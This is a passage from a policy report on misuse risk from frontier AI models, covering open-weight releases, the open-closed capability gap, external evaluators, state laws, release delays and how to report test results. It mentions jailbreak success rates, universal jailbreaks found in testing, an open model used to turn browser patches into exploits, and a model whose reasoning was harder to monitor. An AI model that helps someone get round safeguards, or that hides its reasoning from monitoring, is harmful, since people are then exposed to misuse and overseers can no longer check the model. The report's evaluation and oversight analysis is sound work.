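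AISI also published its findings too late for anyone to respond by withholding the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, but AISI's findings came out on 8 December. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that developers can watch for problems and change their plans, but the 12 days between Moonshot's two releases left little time for that.

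### When similar models are already available

Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with other models. It told reporters that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Maier also reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months.

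One argument is that a release adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) questioned whether restricting Anthropic's models still mattered, given the progress of open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that a leak of Claude Mythos's weights in April would have caused more incidents but no disaster. His evidence is that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached roughly that level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of critical software flaws was revealed in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A month is a short time to judge by, since intruders may stay hidden for longer.

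Those who reply that each release shifts the baseline can point to Moonshot's own test, in which K3.1 Pro adds nothing compared with DeepSeek's model but nearly 48 points compared with K3. DeepSeek can in turn cite K3.1 Pro to justify its next release. The same dispute over baselines arises for hosted models, but their developers can tighten safeguards if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

The baseline has moved quickly in 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large jump, and they urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

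Comparing a new model with a rival is fair evidence about that one release if the rival is also downloadable, costs about as much to run and has had the same retraining. OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss's rivals, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. But no number of such comparisons can show that the total risk is acceptable. Open developers would need a fixed limit that applies to all of them, which governments could impose. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered downloadable weights, Chinese developers could no longer justify their releases by pointing to each other's.

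### How long closed safeguards can hold an ability back

The developer of a hosted model can keep its own product from helping criminals, but it can't stop others from releasing the weights of an equally capable one. Its safeguards therefore keep an ability from the public only until open models have it too.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated this gap for Epoch AI on 16 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). According to Lambert, GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for over a month by 16 October, so the wait for an open model of that level was probably closer to five or six months.

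Other estimates are similar or shorter. In July AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability and found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Raschka counts the days since a hosted model first reached the same score, so the figure rose to 93 by 3 December because 29 more days had passed.

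Astra came out in September and scored 171 on Epoch's index. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar cyber skills will be available in March or April 2027. Criminals could then get that ability even if OpenAI's safeguards had worked perfectly.

Six months is still valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws. If software owners fixed half of their remaining serious flaws every two months, about 35% would be left after three months and about 11% after six and a half. A developer that cites its safeguards as protection for society should therefore say how long it expects the protection to last and what it is doing to help defenders in the meantime.

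Models with downloadable weights already pose some of the danger. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Nobody can now add a safeguard to downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, so browser makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

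### What defenders gain

Open models have some advantages for defenders over hosted ones. A bank can search its own code for flaws without sending that code, or a list of its weaknesses, to another company. A researcher in a country that OpenAI's trusted access scheme doesn't serve can use an open model without anyone's approval. A government order switched off Fable 5 overnight, which can't happen to an open model. Security teams can also adapt open models to unusual systems. Moonshot argues that this helps organisations inspect older software that rarely gets a security review.

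These benefits are largest for tasks that hosted models refuse most often. By default, Astra is almost useless for writing proof-of-concept exploits, so a small testing firm without trusted access may get more useful work from a weaker open model. Independent researchers also need weights to study how safeguards fail, and much of what they know about tampering comes from open models.

The benefits to defenders do not automatically cancel the risks, because attackers need only one unfixed flaw and many organisations are slow to install updates. A developer could measure both the benefits and the risks before publishing a model. To measure the benefits, it could give the model to a group of hospitals, utilities and small software projects for three months, count the serious flaws they found and fixed, and compare that number with the results of similar groups using the best open model already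 available.

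## Opening the evidence to outside checks

Developers run most tests of whether criminals can misuse their models, or they choose and pay the testers. They also decide which results to publish. Even an honest developer can give a misleading picture, because it has a product to sell and makes many small choices about what to test and how to word the results. Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that people outside the leading companies have no dependable way to check those companies' claims about safety and security.

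A dispute about a different risk shows how much wording can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but only someone with access to the private version could see how close the estimate was to two. A developer could mislead readers about misuse in the same way, by announcing that fewer than 5% of attackers succeed when its best estimate is 4.9%.

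### Five kinds of outside check

The main kinds of check differ in what the checker can see and in how far the checker depends on the developer:

| Check | What the checker sees | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, read by outsiders | Only what the developer publishes | The developer | The developer | The card itself |
| Paid evaluator | The model, and sometimes its safeguards | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | The developer | What the contract allows |
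| Government institute | What the developer agrees to share | Mostly the institute | Taxpayers | What the institute chooses to release, usually without details that would help attackers |
| Embedded assessor | Internal tools, documents and staff | The assessor, within an agreed scope | Often the developer | Findings, after any redactions |
| Statutory audit | Records that show whether the developer complied | The law sets the subject | The developer | A summary |

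Access is greatest for embedded assessors and least for people who read only a system card. Government institutes depend least on the developer for money, though they may face political pressure. The law defines a statutory auditor's task, but the developer still hires the auditor.

A bad result from any of these checks does not by itself stop a release. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model after making repairs. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which do not depend on any agreed test.

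The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. That knowledge is a good reason to keep internal testing, but it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the results.

### Government institutes

In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart so they could test the model's cyber abilities and safeguards. Institutes like these can hire specialists, handle secret information about real attackers and test rival companies' models in the same way. But AISI depends on developers to give it early access and the right version to test. It could not reach a conclusion about the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because OpenAI sent it the wrong version.

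The American body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name and purpose several times. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports that the administration then rebuilt a version of early model testing under pressure over national security. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

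CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a result, but it gives companies reason to wonder whether a bad rating reflects their safeguards or their relations with the administration, and the public reason to wonder the same about a good rating. The centre could answer both doubts by publishing its methods and pass marks before it tests a model.

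CAISSI's independence will matter more if its powers grow. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress could let the centre decide when a developer must pause. A test by the centre could then stop a release, which no outside test can do now.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

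Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic instead lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions, and it has named three evaluators.

The first evaluator is METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace, and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

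An earlier arrangement between METR and Anthropic shows how to make redactions less damaging. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. With that disclosure, readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

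The second is Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and safeguard testing among Faculty's tasks, both directly relevant to misuse. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic pays for the evaluation and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

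On the day Anthropic announced this partnership, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to take no payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. It may still find serious weaknesses, but a clean report from it would be weaker evidence than one from an organisation with less business at stake.

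SecureBio, the third evaluator, specialises in biological risks, so it is unlikely to reveal much about hacking or scams.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough either. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR's main power is to publish. In November it published a disagreement with Anthropic, judging it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

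A bigger limitation for anyone worried about crime is that embedded assessment mostly concerns what models do on their own initiative. The most detailed proposal, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. But it would first cover the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the company's models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise examined agents working inside those companies.

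To check claims about misuse, embedded assessors could draw a random sample of banned accounts and recalculate how long each had been active. They could also read a sample of unflagged conversations to look for missed scams, or plant test accounts without telling the company's investigators. Outsiders can't do any of this from a system card, so developers should add these checks to the assessors' scope.

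Evaluators disagree about how to use such access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for that, so assessors should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publication would also let other scientists judge the assessors' work. Apollo's approach already seems practical for cyber misuse, because a developer can state exactly which attackers should fail at which task. Cotra's advice fits fraud better, because nobody has published a good measurement of how many victims one criminal can handle using a model.

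### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The American rules are state laws that apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rules | Main deadline | Cyber misuse | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | First report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Not named, though mass deception might count as harmful manipulation |
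| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Covers catastrophic attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Covers theft by deception, with the same limits |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident report within 72 hours | Probably similar to California's | Probably similar to California's |
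| Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Independent audits from 1 January 2028 | Depends largely on the developer's own framework | Depends largely on the developer's own framework |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. The code also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

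California's law covers only single incidents that involve mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Within that limit, it counts expert help to a person making a chemical or biological weapon, but it includes cyberattacks and theft only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, which excludes expert help to a hacker. The ShinyHunters thefts would probably not qualify, since people directed them and nobody has shown damage on that scale. Romance scams fall even further outside the law because each has a separate victim.

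California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before release and to disclose how far outsiders took part. It bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers. These duties may do more for outside scrutiny than the incident reports, which the state will publish only as anonymised totals. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

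Illinois has the strongest requirements for outside checks. Developers will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but if the framework has no threshold for fraud, the company could pass without testing for it. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about auditing and its pitfalls.

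The reporting deadlines can help a regulator warn other companies and compare what a developer promised with what happened, but none of them would help stop an attack that takes three hours.

### What a delayed release shows

Holding back a finished product costs money, so a delay can be more convincing than a statement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber level. It expanded its testing and paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September.

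Anthropic's delay concerned misuse more directly. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said the company had paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. He added that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

These decisions show that an unfavourable internal result can change a company's plans. Anthropic's decision is especially informative because the company admitted that a specific safeguard was inadequate. A developer interested only in publicity might have kept that quiet.

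Outsiders still can't verify much. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell how much time or revenue it lost by pausing. Anthropic hasn't said what catch rate its classifiers reached or what rate they need to reach. Either company could also have had other reasons to wait, such as a fault in the product. And a delay doesn't show whether models already on sale are safe, or whether the company decided not to delay other dangerous models.

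The decision to end a delay needs as much scrutiny as the decision to begin it. Suppose inadequate safeguards have a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that tests them five times, with independent results, has about a 41% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵). It could then release the model in good faith without having improved the safeguards. To rule this out, the developer should set the pass mark when the delay begins, give it to an outside assessor and publish the result of every round. In June, CAISI tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the repair. A similar comparison would show what Anthropic gained from its extra six weeks.

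### Independent ratings

People who can't read every company's safety documents may prefer a grade. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers criticised even the leading companies. They found that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They also complained of a "moving goalpost", because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, but praised its outside testing and regular reports on malicious use.

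Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the other four companies did not. Anthropic has publicly defended its weaker promise by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. Its November delay suggests that it will still sometimes stop alone, though no rule obliges it to. OpenAI has acted on one of the reviewers' points, that it should assess the risks of internal use beforehand. In September it reported that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, though the company's leaders still decide on releases.

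These grades are a poor guide to how well a company's systems resist misuse. They combine cybersecurity tests with topics such as military contracts, privacy and whistleblowing. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Fable 5 and Astra were released. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The index is most useful for finding what a company has failed to publish. A bank choosing a model should look at individual indicators, such as outside testing and bug bounties, and ignore the overall grade.

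### Explaining results to non-specialists

A statement for the public should let a reader work out who tried what, how hard they tried and what they did not try. If sixty testers all failed to get an exploit from the invented version 4.1, its developer might be tempted to announce that the model "blocked 100% of attacks". This would be more accurate:

> In November, 60 people with undergraduate-level security training each spent 40 hours trying to get version 4.1 to write a working attack on a recently published flaw. None succeeded. If many similar people tried, up to about one in 20 might succeed. The test did not cover experts or scams. We paid an outside firm to run it.

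It is only five sentences long, and a journalist could repeat it without making it false.

When a developer compares a model with an older one, readers need to know both how much it has improved and how often it still fails. OpenAI's public overview calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. In the system card's test of the two models without their other safeguards, the share of cyber jailbreak prompts that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%. A developer could truthfully describe this as a nearly fivefold improvement or as a failure on about one prompt in twelve.

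A company also gives readers more reason to believe its good results when it reports setbacks. In the same overview, for example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The developer should also tell people which precautions the result doesn't replace. A bank should still call customers back to confirm large payments, even if one chatbot refuses to write scam messages. A family should still agree on a password for emergency calls, since a scammer can clone a voice with another company's product.

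### Publishing enough to be checked

Some details would help attackers more than readers, most clearly a working jailbreak, but also the exact rules that trigger an account ban. A developer can publish other details without giving criminals instructions, including the number of testers, their skills and hours, the kinds of task, every success rate with its margin of error, and the time each repair took.

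A developer can show the evidence it does not publish to people with a reason to see it. AISI, CAISSI or an embedded assessor could receive the prompts and full answers, then say publicly whether the developer's summary is fair. More access brings more risk of leaks, so the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up a matrix, for closed models only, that sets out the risks of each level of access and the precautions they call for.

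Sometimes the evaluator has to hide the test prompts from the developer, because the developer could otherwise train its safeguards on them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google DeepMind's staff expect hiding prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

A developer can also prove that it did not change a secret test after testing began. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file of test requests and pass marks. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different fingerprint. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer has not since dropped the hardest requests or lowered the pass mark. The hash does not show whether the requests were any good, so the auditor still has to read them.
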